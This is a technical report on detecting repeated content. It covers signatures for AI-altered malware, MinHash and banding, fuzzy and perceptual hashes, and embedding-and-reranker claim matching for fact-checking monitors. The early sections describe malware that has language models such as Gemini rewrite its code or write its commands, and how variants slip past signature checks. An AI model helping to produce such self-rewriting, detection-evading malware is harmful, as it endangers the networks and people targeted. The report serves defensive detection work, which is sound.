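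Hortea and colleagues call this variety "wide but shallow". A program can have both wide variety and an invariant. If its parts have k₁, k₂ and k₃ possible versions, there are k₁ × k₂ × k₃ possible programs. Adding a join with only one version leaves that number unchanged, and the join appears in every program. Mean distance can mislead in the same way. If the joins make up 5% of the code, the other 95% could be completely different each time and a signature on the joins would still match.

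The joins stayed the same because the experiment required each part to fit the others through fixed names. The result shows what happens with programs built from separate parts, but it is little evidence of whether the model could have varied the joins. The researchers warn that a program written in one piece would have no such joins, so the same kind of signature might not work. Such a program would still have to open files and send data, but the researchers examined only the code, not what it does when it runs.

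A third test used embeddings of the code. When variety was requested, all 100 versions formed a single group for three of the four parts. The researchers regard this as a danger because a defender couldn't tell the variants apart. It might help someone who only wants to recognise them as the same malware. But the comparison included only malicious programs, so it doesn't show whether the embeddings would separate these from harmless programs that also read and send files.

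Each working program cost an average of $0.41 when variety was not requested and $0.73 when it was. Much smaller models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, were far less useful. The largest of the seven tested produced a working file-finding part in 5.1% of 2,480 attempts. Its versions had a mean distance of 0.45, higher than Claude's, but Hortea and colleagues attribute this to faulty code, such as stray text in the middle of a file. A large distance therefore indicates useful variety only if the programs work properly.

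### AI-altered malware outside the laboratory

Google's security researchers have found a few programs that use a language model to change their own code, though the most ambitious ones were still experiments. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, a program designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code. In one version, the developer had switched off the function that installs the new code. Another version requested a complete rewrite every hour. Google judged that the program was still in development and could not yet compromise a victim's network or device.

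The hourly version also shows why some parts of a program can stay the same through rewriting. Each new copy had to include the same decoy program, the key that gave it access to Gemini, and the logic for requesting the next rewrite. The model could reword that logic, but the key had to stay the same to work. The key can therefore serve as a signature for detecting the malware, and the company that runs the model can also cancel it. Google said it had disabled the assets connected with the malware.

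The same report lists PROMPTSTEAL as already in use by a Russian state-backed group against Ukraine. The program uses a language model to write the commands it runs on the victim's computer, but not to rewrite itself.

The February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes HONESTCUE, malware that has Gemini write its second stage, the code that downloads and runs another piece of malware. HONESTCUE compiles this code in memory without saving it to disk. Its request to Gemini is fixed, so it could serve as a signature, but Google notes that the request would probably not look malicious out of context. Google thinks HONESTCUE is probably a proof of concept by one person or a small group. A single account submitted many samples with small, incremental changes to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products. Google suspects that the account's owner was testing what the products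 would detect, as an adaptive sender would.

The May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* links CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malicious programs already past the experimental stage, to attacks on Ukrainian organisations by groups with suspected ties to Russia. Their developers used AI to add harmless code that hides the harmful part. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, and comments in CANFAIL's code label the unused blocks. Such padding can change a file's hash and overall appearance, but it leaves the harmful instructions in place. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's latest report led with attackers' growing use of systems in which several AI agents work together autonomously.

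Most AI-written malware may never reach a victim. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks examined 405 samples linked to AI and found that only 12 had reached computers in actual use. In the company's own account, *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom maintains that existing tools for detecting suspicious behaviour stop AI-written code. Palo Alto Networks sells such tools, and its count can't include malware that nobody recognised as AI-written.

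Some malicious programs have no earlier variants to compare them with. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a script that the security company Huntress recovered from a break-in that June. An AI model had apparently written it just to collect details of the users and computers on one network, so there was no earlier copy to take a signature from. The rest of the attack followed a familiar pattern. The intruder logged in remotely with stolen credentials, put tools in a common Windows folder, and copied data out through legitimate cloud services. A monitor can look for that pattern whatever the script looks like, but it has to distinguish intruders from network administrators, who also log in remotely, run scripts and use cloud services.

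## Finding near-copies by shared fragments

The misspelled copy of the reservoir claim differs from the original in only two words, but a signature made from the whole sentence doesn't match. The remedy that needs the least computing is to cut each text into many short, overlapping fragments and count how many two texts share. A typing error then changes only the fragments that contain it. In *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, Broder (1997) worked out how to do this for tens of millions of web pages.

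### Jaccard similarity

Let A be the set of fragments in one text and B the set in another. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of fragments found in both, divided by the number found in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It ranges from 0, for texts with no fragment in common, to 1, for texts with exactly the same fragments.

If the fragments are pairs of neighbouring words, ignoring capitals and punctuation, the original claim has ten, from "the northfield" to "legal limit". Version (a), with the typing errors, also has ten. The two share the seven pairs from "contains lead" onwards, out of 13 distinct pairs in total, so their similarity is 7/13, or 0.54. The paraphrase (b) has 15 pairs and shares only "ten times" with the original, so their similarity is 1/24, or 0.04.

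| Version | Alarm wanted? | Similarity by word pairs | Similarity by runs of five characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) typing errors | yes | 7/13 = 0.54 | 0.71 |
| (b) paraphrase | yes | 1/24 = 0.04 | 0.25 |
| (c) translation | yes | 0/23 = 0 | 0.10 |
| (d) rebuttal | no | 10/17 = 0.59 | 0.62 |
| (e) other reservoir | no | 8/12 = 0.67 | 0.64 |

When sentences are compared by shared word pairs, both sentences that should not raise an alarm score higher than all three repeats. Comparing short runs of characters works better on (a), because a misspelled word keeps some of its runs, but (a) scores only slightly higher than (e).

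Longer fragments produce fewer chance matches, but an edit is more likely to alter them, since changing one word changes every fragment that contains it. Broder, Glassman and colleagues used fragments of ten words to compare web pages in *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*. The reservoir claim has only two fragments of that length, and both include "Northfield", so (a) and (e) would each score 0. *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter, recommends runs of five characters for e-mails and nine for long documents such as research articles.

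Jaccard similarity also drops when one text is much longer than the other, even if the longer one includes the shorter word for word. Broder's second measure, containment, avoids this by dividing the number of shared fragments by the number in only one of the texts. The rebuttal contains all ten of the original's word pairs, so the original's containment in the rebuttal is 1. Containment suits a monitor that searches for short claims quoted in long articles, though it doesn't show whether the article endorses the claim.

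### MinHash

Storing and comparing every fragment of every document takes a lot of space and time. MinHash replaces each set of fragments with a short list of numbers, called a sketch, and estimates the Jaccard similarity of two sets by comparing their sketches.

1. Choose a hash function that gives every possible fragment what is in effect a random number.
2. Apply it to all the fragments in a document and keep only the smallest result.
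3. Repeat with other hash functions, say 100 in total, to get a sketch of 100 numbers.
4. Compare two sketches position by position. The share of positions that agree is the estimate.

To see why this works, consider the 13 word pairs that occur in the original claim, in version (a), or in both. Under a random numbering, each of the 13 is equally likely to have the smallest number. If that pair is "ten times", which both sentences contain, both keep its number and the two minimums agree. If it is "northfield reservoir", only the original contains it, so the misspelled copy has to keep a larger number and the minimums differ. They agree exactly when the smallest number falls on one of the seven shared pairs, which has a probability of 7/13. The same argument works for any two sets, so the chance of agreement always equals the Jaccard similarity. (It assumes that no two fragments get the same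 number, which is nearly true if the range of numbers is large.)

With k hash functions, the typical error of the estimate is √(J(1 − J)/k), or about 0.05 for J = 0.54 and k = 100. Broder's original version uses a single random ordering and keeps the smallest 100 or so numbers, instead of one number from each of many orderings, but the reasoning is the same. Broder considered 100 samples reasonable and 200 more than enough, which meant storing 300 to 800 bytes per document.

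### Banding

Even short sketches take a long time to compare if there are enough of them. A million documents form about half a trillion pairs, and *Finding Similar Items* calculates that checking them at a millionth of a second each would take almost six days. Banding avoids most of this work by picking out candidates, the pairs similar enough to be worth comparing.

The computer divides each sketch into b bands of r numbers. It treats the numbers in each band as a single key and groups documents by that key. Two documents become candidates if they share a key in at least one band. Each lookup is as quick as a search for an exact signature, but a document has b chances to match.

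If two documents have similarity s, the probability that they agree on all r numbers in a given band is s^r. The probability that they fail to do so in every one of the b bands is (1 − s^r)^b. They therefore become candidates with probability

1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Suppose a sketch of 100 numbers has 20 bands of five. For a pair with a similarity of 0.8, the chance of agreeing in any given band is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The chance of agreeing in none of the 20 is 0.67²⁰, or about 0.0004, so the method misses about one such pair in 3,000. At a similarity of 0.3, about 5% of pairs become candidates.

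The values of r and b determine where this change happens. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes cleaning text for training AI models, uses 14 bands of eight numbers. The table applies the formula to both settings.

| Similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.047 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.470 | 0.053 |
| 0.7 | 0.975 | 0.565 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.924 |
| 0.9 | over 0.9999 | 0.9996 |

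The second setting produces far fewer unnecessary comparisons but misses almost 8% of pairs at a similarity of 0.8. Those misses matter little when removing near-copies from a training collection, but for a monitor each one could be a missed repeat. If the fragments were word pairs, even the looser setting would make (a) a candidate only 60% of the time, compared with 94% for the Eastbrook sentence. A monitor of single sentences therefore needs more bands or shorter bands.

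The method has changed little since the 1990s. *PUFFER* (2026), a system for removing near-copies from growing text collections, still uses MinHash with the same banding formula.

### Similar files and similar images

For files, the counterpart is a fuzzy hash, which stays similar when the file changes slightly. According to *Combining AI and AM* (2022), Kornblum introduced the idea in the mid-2000s to find altered documents and parts of files. A widely used program, ssdeep, divides a file into chunks based on its content rather than a fixed number of bytes, then hashes each chunk and joins the results into one string. Inserting a byte near the start therefore changes one or two chunks and usually leaves the later ones unchanged. To compare two files, ssdeep counts the edits needed to turn one string into the other and converts the count into a score from 0 to 100, as *SIREN* (2025) explains.

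An alternative tool, sdhash, selects statistically rare features of a file. *Fuzzy Hashing as Perturbation-Consistent Adversarial Kernel Embedding* (2018) reports that sdhash can still recognise a file after random changes to up to 1.1% of it, and that it withstands such changes better than ssdeep. In the NotPetya component from Stevens's example, 1.1% would be about 520 bytes.

Fuzzy hashes withstand random changes better than deliberately chosen ones. *BCD* (2021), a comparison of hashing methods on program code, notes that small, targeted changes can easily make ssdeep produce a completely different result. The security company Trend Micro developed TLSH partly in response to this weakness. TLSH gives a distance instead of a score, with 0 for a match and no upper limit, and needs at least 50 bytes of input. *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026) names TLSH, ssdeep and sdhash as the most common options,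 and VirusTotal uses them. But *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025) concludes that no similarity hash deals effectively with evasion. Encrypted viruses, for example, leave few shared bytes for any hash to find. Fuzzy hashes may also do badly on programs like the AI-written ones that Hortea and colleagues caught with a single signature, because most of the code around the fixed joins varied.

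Saving an image in another format can completely change the file's bytes, even though the picture looks the same. Facebook's PDQ is a 256-bit perceptual hash, computed from the picture's appearance. To compare two hashes, software counts the bits that differ. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), an independent test, found near-perfect performance on resized and converted images. In the worst result, the difference was only one fifteenth of the maximum allowed for a match. Rotation and cropping greatly reduced performance. Storing extra hashes for rotated and mirrored versions can help, but using them effectively would require changing the matching limit substantially.

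Researchers have set that limit very differently. Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2021), in *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms*, counted two images as similar if fewer than 31 bits differed. Hale, Belisario and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election*, allowed 30% of the bits to differ, or 76 out of 256. Unrelated images should differ in about half of their bits.

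### Missed repeats and shared boilerplate

Translation removes nearly every shared fragment, and a thorough paraphrase removes most of them. Matching by fragments fails in these cases, which are common enough to matter. Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues studied a WhatsApp tipline, a number people could forward suspicious messages to, during India's 2019 election. Of the 257 groups of similar messages that contained a checkable claim, 54 included more than one language.

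Differences in length also cause misses. In the Brazilian study, one popular group of WhatsApp messages averaged 3,945 characters, while a tweet could have at most 280. Even if a tweet copied part of such a message exactly, the Jaccard similarity between the tweet and the message could hardly exceed 280/3,945, or 0.07. Hale and colleagues compared embeddings instead, but got many false matches between long messages and short tweets. Containment would find the copied passage, but not a short summary in new words.

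False matches often come from boilerplate, stock text that unrelated documents share. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) studied posts that Facebook users copied from one another. Four phrases of four words, including "copy and paste this", each appeared in more than 200 separate families of posts. AI output probably has the same problem, because models reuse openings and warnings in answers to different questions.

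Broder and colleagues dealt with boilerplate by ignoring any fragment that occurred in more than 1,000 documents. Nearly all the most common fragments were machine-generated, and they could make quite different pages look alike. A monitor can't safely copy this rule unchanged. If a false claim spread to thousands of posts, its fragments would become common, and the monitor would ignore them just when the claim was most popular. It would be safer to count how common each fragment is in a separate collection of ordinary text.

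### How many repeats are near-copies

Comparing fragments is worthwhile only if enough repeats keep most of their wording, and on the Indian tipline they often did. People sent in 88,662 text messages, only 37,823 of them distinct, so 57% were exact repeats. Grouping the distinct texts by embedding left 20,856 groups. Another 19% of the messages were therefore variants of a text already in a group, and the remaining 24% were the first in their group. Fragment matching would catch only part of that 19%, because the embeddings also matched some paraphrases and translations.

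The Facebook study measured editing more directly. One political post began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care". Of its copies, 89% were identical to a version that a friend of the user had already posted, and 11% introduced a new edit. In only a handful of the 4,087 families did more than half the copies introduce a new edit, mostly because the post asked people to add something about themselves. On average, a four-word fragment from the middle of a family's most popular version survived in 70% of the family's other versions, compared with 59% for the first fragment and 50% for the last.

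These figures probably make copying look more faithful than it is in general. Nearly all the posts told readers to copy them. Adamic and colleagues also used shared words and four-word fragments to decide which posts belonged together, so a post that retold the message entirely in new words would not have appeared in the data.

Copying is even more concentrated in some kinds of abuse. Meta's *Analyzing the intention behind harm in order to prevent it* found that more than 90% of the child-exploitation material the company reported to the US authorities' clearing house over two months was identical or visually similar to material it had reported before. Copies of six videos made up more than half. Known material is easier to find than new material, however, so its share of all material in circulation may be lower. *Jettisoning Junk Messaging in the Era of End-to-End Encryption* (2021) traced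 about 232,000 junk messages on WhatsApp to some 2,800 different texts.

The Brazilian tiplines received more varied material, and 78% of the groups there contained a single item. But a few large groups can still hold many of the messages. For example, one video arrived 210 times.

There is less evidence about AI systems. Schelpe (2026), in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examined 13,197 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Exact matching identified 5.8% as duplicates, and MinHash with a similarity threshold of 0.9 identified 31.3%, more than five times as many. Some of the people who wrote these prompts may have reused a template with different contents. And because the study examined prompts, it doesn't show how often the models' answers repeat one another, which is the information needed to monitor AI output.

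Comparing fragments takes little computing time, which is a reason to start there even when the share of near-copies is uncertain. In the 1990s, Broder and colleagues grouped 30 million web pages in about 10.5 days of processor time, or roughly 0.03 seconds per page, and found that 12.3 million of them belonged to a group of identical or similar pages. A fact-checker has a much smaller job. Comparing 80 fact-checks with 100,000 sentences requires eight million comparisons, which would take eight seconds without banding, at a millionth of a second each.

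A match can also show the reviewer what changed. For the Eastbrook sentence, the only unmatched word pairs are "the eastbrook" and "eastbrook reservoir", so the reviewer can see at once that the place is different. For the rebuttal, the unmatched pairs include "is false".

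## Matching claims by meaning

Comparing fragments finds lightly edited copies, but the paraphrase (b) and the Spanish translation (c) share almost no fragments with the original claim. Embeddings can place such sentences close together, but they also do this with different claims, such as the ones about Northfield and Eastbrook. Most claim matching systems therefore use embeddings to find candidates, then a slower model to examine them more closely.

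### The four steps

1. The system computes an embedding for every fact-check in advance and stores it. When a new claim arrives, the system computes an embedding for that too.
2. It retrieves the fact-checks whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the claim's, often the top 50 or 100.
3. A reranker, a slower and more accurate model, reads the claim together with each candidate and puts the candidates in a new order.
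4. A similarity limit, a language model or a person decides whether the best candidate really matches.

An embedding model processes each text separately, so its summary of a fact-check is the same whichever claim it is compared with. A reranker processes both texts together and can detect a difference in a single name or number, but it is slower. Rashid, Baniya and colleagues (2026), in *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026*, used a language model to score 50 candidate documents for each of 6,076 social media posts. Scoring these 303,800 pairs took about 11 hours on two graphics processors. At the same speed, scoring all 10,000 documents in the collection for every post would have taken about three months.

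Many research tests stop after the third step, but a monitor can't, because a ranked list always has a first item, even when no fact-check applies. For example, nobody has checked the Eastbrook claim, so the Northfield fact-check would probably rank first for it. Working tools therefore need a rule for when to show nothing. The tool described in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) looks up the first 100 characters of a text in a database of debunked claims and shows only matches that score above 40. Searching with only the opening makes the query resemble a title and helps prevent distant matches.

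### Scoring a ranked list

A common measure of the first three steps is mean average precision over the top 20 results, or MAP@20. When a claim has one correct fact-check, its score is 1 divided by that fact-check's rank, or 0 if the fact-check isn't in the top 20. Suppose the correct fact-check comes first for one claim, fourth for another and nowhere in the top 20 for a third. Then

MAP@20 = (1 + 1/4 + 0) / 3 = 0.42

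If a claim has several correct fact-checks, its score is the average of the precision at each rank where one appears. If they appear at ranks 1 and 4, the precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/4 at rank 4, so the claim scores 0.75.

Most of the credit is for first place. Moving the only correct fact-check from second to first adds 0.5 to a claim's score, while moving it from twentieth to tenth adds just 0.05. Success@10, the share of claims with at least one correct fact-check in the top ten, is more useful if a person will read the whole list anyway.

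Researchers normally compute both measures on claims known to have a fact-check. The measures show how well a system finds the right match, but they don't count false alarms on claims without a fact-check.

### Testing retrieval with edited claims

In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) tested how well retrieval works after a claim has undergone the kinds of changes people make when passing it on. They applied five kinds of edit at low and high strength. For the sixth, dialect, they used African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish and Jamaican Patois.

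| Kind of edit | Low strength | High strength |
|---|---|---|
| capitals | ordinary capitalisation | the whole claim in capitals |
| typing errors and slang | the version closest to the original | the version furthest from it |
| negation | one negation | a double negation |
| replaced names | one name | every name |
| rewriting by a language model | the version closest to the original | the version furthest from it |
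| dialect | no separate strengths | no separate strengths |

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, made all the edits except the changes to capitals, which a simple program can make. It wrote five candidate versions of each claim. In a separate step, it checked these versions and discarded any that no longer fitted the fact-check, changed the main claim or didn't sound like something a social media user would write.

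Three of the researchers reviewed 60 of the edited claims and found that the model had made the intended kind of edit in 96.7% of them. Every edit that the checker approved was valid (100% precision), but it rejected nearly half of the valid edits (55.67% recall). Stronger edits failed the check more often, so the claims that passed may be easier to match than those in real use.

The researchers applied the edits to two datasets. One matches tweets to 14,231 short statements of checked claims, averaging 19 words. The other matches claims to 59,951 full fact-check articles, averaging 682 words. They compared twelve retrieval methods: the keyword method BM25 and eleven embedding models. The table shows how MAP@20, in points out of 100, changed for five of these methods on the short statements, before any reranking.

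| Retrieval method | All capitals | Typing errors (high) | One negation | All names replaced | Jamaican Patois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.0 | −15.0 | +0.5 | −12.4 | −6.7 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | −35.4 | −13.9 | +1.8 | −5.4 | −11.4 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.0 | −8.4 | +0.2 | −9.8 | −7.5 |
| sentence-t5-large | −9.9 | −5.4 | −27.2 | −5.4 | −3.4 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

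Differences of about a point mean little, because the test set had only 202 claims and only 110 of them had a valid version with every name replaced.

The largest loss occurs because the model all-distilroberta-v1 treats "Apple" and "apple" as different words, so it processes a claim in capitals as unfamiliar text. Converting everything to lower case first, as some of the other models do, would fix this.

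The loss of 27.2 points on negated claims probably comes from training. The Sentence-T5 models' training data included pairs of contradictory sentences, and the models learned to place the two sentences in each pair far apart. Whether that is a fault depends on the definition of a match. Magomere and colleagues count a claim and its denial as matching because the same fact-check applies to both. Someone looking only for repeats of the Northfield claim would want a model that places the rebuttal (d) further away.

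Replaced names raise a similar problem. Some replacements are nicknames for the same person, and any monitor should still match those claims. But the researchers' examples also include changing "a Harvard study" to "an Oxford study", which makes it a different claim under a definition based on truth conditions. A model that learns to ignore such changes may also learn to ignore the difference between Northfield and Eastbrook. MAP@20 wouldn't reveal this, since every claim in the test has a correct match.

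NV-Embed-v2 did best in this comparison, but it has 7 billion parameters, more than 60 times as many as all-mpnet-base-v2. It still lost 13.0 points on the full articles when every name changed. Magomere and colleagues suggest that changed names do more damage when the text to be found is long.

Rewriting by a language model sometimes improved matching. On the short statements, it raised the score of all-distilroberta-v1 by 3.5 points at low strength and 5.3 at high strength. The language model probably brought untidy tweets closer to the wording of the fact-checks by turning them into plainer sentences or adding related words. Search engines rewrite queries for the same reason. On the full articles the results were mixed, and all-mpnet-base-v2 lost 9.2 points at high strength. None of these rewrites was meant to evade a particular matching system, so the gains are only weak evidence of how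 matching would perform against a sender who adapts to it.

### The limits of reranking

A reranker can only reorder the candidates it receives, so if the system passes it only the top 50 and the correct fact-check is in 51st place, the reranker can't recover it. If retrieval puts the correct fact-check among the candidates for 90 claims out of 100, even a perfect reranker would give a MAP@20 of at most 0.90. *MultiMind at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Abootorabi, Ghahramani Kure and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system reranked a fixed pool of 15 candidates, so its Success@20 was the same with or without reranking.

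Magomere and colleagues compared seven rerankers on unedited claims. They chose one that scored 0.918, almost as high as a reranker based on GPT-4o (0.919), and cost much less. They used it to reorder the top 50 candidates. The next table shows how much lower edited claims scored than unedited ones on the short statements, first with retrieval alone and then with reranking applied to both.

| Edit and retrieval model | Loss with retrieval alone | Loss with reranking |
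|---|---|---|
| all capitals, all-distilroberta-v1 | 35.4 | 25.5 |
| one negation, sentence-t5-large | 27.2 | 18.5 |
| all names replaced, all-mpnet-base-v2 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| one negation, NV-Embed-v2 | 0.5 | 7.6 |

Reranking nearly removed the loss from replaced names, which suggests that the correct statement was usually still among the 50 candidates. It removed less than a third of the loss from capitals. In the last row, the reranker caused most of the loss. NV-Embed-v2 had hardly any difficulty with negated claims, but the reranker moved correct statements down the list. The researchers suggest giving the reranker fewer candidates when retrieval is already strong, or leaving it out. For full articles, reranking helped even the strongest models, perhaps because the reranker could read a whole article while the retrieval models compared one paragraph at a time.

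### Three repairs

Large embedding models withstand edits better, but they are slower and need more storage. NV-Embed-v2 produces 4,096 numbers for each text, compared with 768 for all-mpnet-base-v2. Magomere and colleagues therefore tried to improve the smaller model in three ways.

The first was fine-tuning, or further training, on 1,195 tweets paired with their correct fact-checks. This moved each tweet's embedding closer to that of its own fact-check and away from those of others, including one that BM25 had wrongly ranked highly.

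The second repair used pairs of differently worded versions of one claim. GPT-4o produced 11,593 pairs of original and edited claims, which grew to 70,954 when the researchers also paired the edits with each other. They then trained a copy of the model to give both versions the embedding that the unchanged model gave to the first. If M is the unchanged model, M′ the copy, s one version and t the other, training reduces

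(M(s) − M′(s))² + (M(s) − M′(t))²

The first term keeps the copy close to what the model already does well. The second makes the copy treat t as though it were s. A language model can cheaply produce many edited claims for this training.

The third repair was normalisation, in which GPT-4o rewrote each incoming claim in a standard form before retrieval. This needs no training, but it requires a call to a large language model for every new claim. GPT-4o also refused to process two claims with sensitive political or religious content. Such refusals are a risk for any monitor that relies on a commercial model to read harmful text.

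The table gives MAP@20 for the short statements and for a separate collection of unfamiliar claims. The two middle columns show scores for the same claims before and after typing errors were added. The researchers call the second repair "robust" training.

| System | No typing errors | With typing errors | Unfamiliar claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| with robust training | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
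| with fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| with normalisation | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| with fine-tuning and normalisation | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.64 |

Fine-tuning raised both scores but widened the gap between them from 0.08 to 0.13. The model got better at matching claims in general, but not much less sensitive to misspelling. Normalisation closed the gap and left the score on clean claims almost unchanged, which explains why it works well with fine-tuning. The pattern was similar for replaced names, where the small model scored 0.66 on edited claims with neither repair and 0.87 with both.

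These scores depend heavily on the test, as the results on unfamiliar claims show. Those claims came from Meedan, a non-profit that supports fact-checkers' tiplines, and differed from the training tweets in period, topic and length. The models had only 1,261 fact-checks to choose from, less than a tenth as many as before, which should have made the task easier. But even NV-Embed-v2 scored only 0.64. The best repair raised the small model's score from 0.53 to 0.62, closing most of the gap to the large one, but both models still scored well below their results on the familiar data.

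### Language models as judges

After retrieval and reranking, the system still has to accept or reject the best candidate. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga tested whether language models could make this decision, using 500 matching and 500 non-matching pairs. They reported F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated it for each of the two labels and averaged the results.

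| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| similarity limit, two embedding models | 76.6% and 77.2% |
| Mistral 7B, with ten examples | 95.0% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned on 1,790 pairs | 96.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, with ten examples and two instructions | 97.2% |

The advantage over a similarity limit looks larger than it should. The researchers set each limit at the median similarity of the matching pairs in a separate sample, so about half of the true matches would fall below it. A method that accepts half of the matches and rejects every non-match gets 75% of these pairs right, and the two similarity limits got about 78% right. A lower limit might have done considerably better.

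The non-matching pairs were also easy. The researchers made them by pairing a tweet with a fact-checked claim that belonged to another tweet, so most are about unrelated subjects. A judge in a real pipeline instead sees the candidates that retrieval found most similar, like the Northfield fact-check for the Eastbrook sentence. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga themselves suggest that existing datasets may not be challenging enough.

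Small changes in the wording of the question had large effects on accuracy. Mistral did best when asked whether two statements referred to the same event. When Llama 3 8B was told to take one statement as true and asked whether the other was true or false, it got 50.2% of the pairs right, no better than guessing, because it fact-checked the statements instead of comparing them. When asked instead whether one statement guaranteed the other, it got 91.8% right. The models tested are all small or old by current standards, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.

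Some of the errors were disagreements about what counts as a match. One pair concerned speed cameras on two British motorways. Under the first statement, anyone driving over 70 mph would get a ticket, while the second gave the limit as 72 mph. The dataset labelled the pair a match, but models rejected it because the numbers differed. A fact-checker who compares truth conditions might well agree with the models.

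In Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga's follow-up study, models wrote the instructions. Mistral reached an F1 of 96.9% with instructions that Llama had written, compared with 95.0% for the best hand-written question. That is about 31 errors per 1,000 pairs instead of 50. Instructions from larger models were no better. One of the more successful prompts asked whether two statements described "the same event, topic, or idea". That wording suits a test where most non-matching pairs are unrelated, but it would probably also count the Northfield rebuttal as a match, and perhaps the Eastbrook sentence.

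*FactReview* provides a somewhat harder test, although it compares claims about scientific papers. A similarity search first proposes pairs of claims from the same paper, and a separate step then judges whether they state the same thing under the same conditions. *FactReview* reports a precision of 96.4% and a recall of 94.1% in an audit of 600 proposed pairs, including rejected ones. High scores are therefore possible even when the candidates are similar, at least if the rules about scope are strict and the search covers one document at a time.

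### When high similarity means little

Judging is harder with a large multilingual collection. In *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025) used two embedding models to search for fact-checks that matched social media posts. The better model put a correct fact-check first for 38.8% of posts and in the top 20 for 88.5%, so for about half of the posts a correct fact-check was on the list but not at the top. When a language model, Qwen3 8B, judged which claims were relevant, the share of posts with a correct first choice rose to 63.1%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share was only 38.9%, almost the same as with retrieval alone.

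The similarity scores did little to separate good matches from bad ones. With the better embedding model, nearly all the top results scored between 0.8 and 1.0. The most frequent top result was a scrap of JavaScript code that had got into the database by mistake. It came first for 12 posts, with an average similarity of 0.81. A link to a file on Google Drive came first for five more. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga's limits of 0.63 and 0.64 would have accepted both, because those limits were set for different embedding models. A similarity limit has to be set separately for each model, and even then it may accept bad matches.

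Vykopal and colleagues call this tendency to retrieve certain items too often "retrieval bias". They also found that the retrieved claims were often about Covid-19 or the war in Ukraine, but this is weaker evidence of bias because many of the posts may have been about those subjects too. The JavaScript is clearer evidence because it can't be the right answer for any post. For a monitor, the simplest remedy is to clean the database and inspect the fact-checks that come up most often.

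### Matching across languages

The largest recent comparison of multilingual systems was the SemEval-2025 Task 7 competition. Its data came from a collection of about 206,000 fact-checks in 39 languages and more than 28,000 social media posts in 27 languages. One track matched posts to fact-checks in the same language, and the other matched them across languages. According to the organisers' overview, *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), 31 teams entered the final test. Many used several stages: retrieval, then reranking and a weighted vote among models.

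*QUST_NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system of this kind. It retrieved 100 candidates, had several rerankers each choose a top ten, and gave more weight to the rerankers that had done better on earlier data. The table shows the average Success@10 after each stage on the development data, followed by the official test result.

| Stage | Same language | Different languages |
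|---|---|---|
| best single retrieval model | 87.9% | 72.6% |
| best single reranker | 93.7% | 80.3% |
| weighted vote | 95.1% | 84.1% |
| official test | 93.6% | 79.3% |

The system came fifth of 28 in the same-language track and seventh of 29 in the cross-language track. Another entry, *Word2winners at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), reports 92% in the same-language track and 85% in the cross-language track. Both systems still failed noticeably more often when the languages differed.

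Translation into English narrows the difference. Abootorabi and colleagues tested the embedding model BGE-M3 without any extra training. On texts in their original languages, its Success@10 was 81% when the post and fact-check shared a language and only 41% when they didn't. Translating everything into English raised the cross-language figure to 50% and slightly lowered the same-language figure, to 79%. Across all the entries, the organisers found that multilingual models on the original texts performed comparably to English models on translations. A monitor can therefore choose between the two approaches largely on cost and the quality of the available translations.

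Language models also judge matches less well when the post and claim are in different languages. Vykopal and colleagues tested six models on 16,000 labelled pairs in 20 languages. Only 16% of the pairs were relevant, and the score is again the average of F1 for the two labels. With English instructions, the models averaged 67.2% when the post and claim shared a language and 61.0% when they didn't. The best of the six, Qwen3 14B, reached 85.2% and 78.2% when told to reason step by step.

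Translating the instructions into the language of the texts lowered Qwen3 14B's same-language score by 4.8 points. Gemma 3 27B did better with translated instructions, but its scores stayed well below Qwen's best. Adding a description of the task usually reduced the harm from translating the instructions. Even the best of these scores is well below the 97% that Gemini achieved on the easier English pairs, though the gap can't be attributed to language alone because the datasets and averaging methods also differ.

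### Checking the evidence before choosing

A reranker normally scores candidates by relevance, which may not separate two documents on the same subject with different findings. Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026*, added a stage in which a language model compares the evidence in the leading candidates. Their system came first among 37 teams in a task at CheckThat!, an annual competition on automated fact-checking. Teams had to match social media posts in English, German or French to the scientific papers they referred to, rather than to fact-checks. There were 10,000 papers to choose from.

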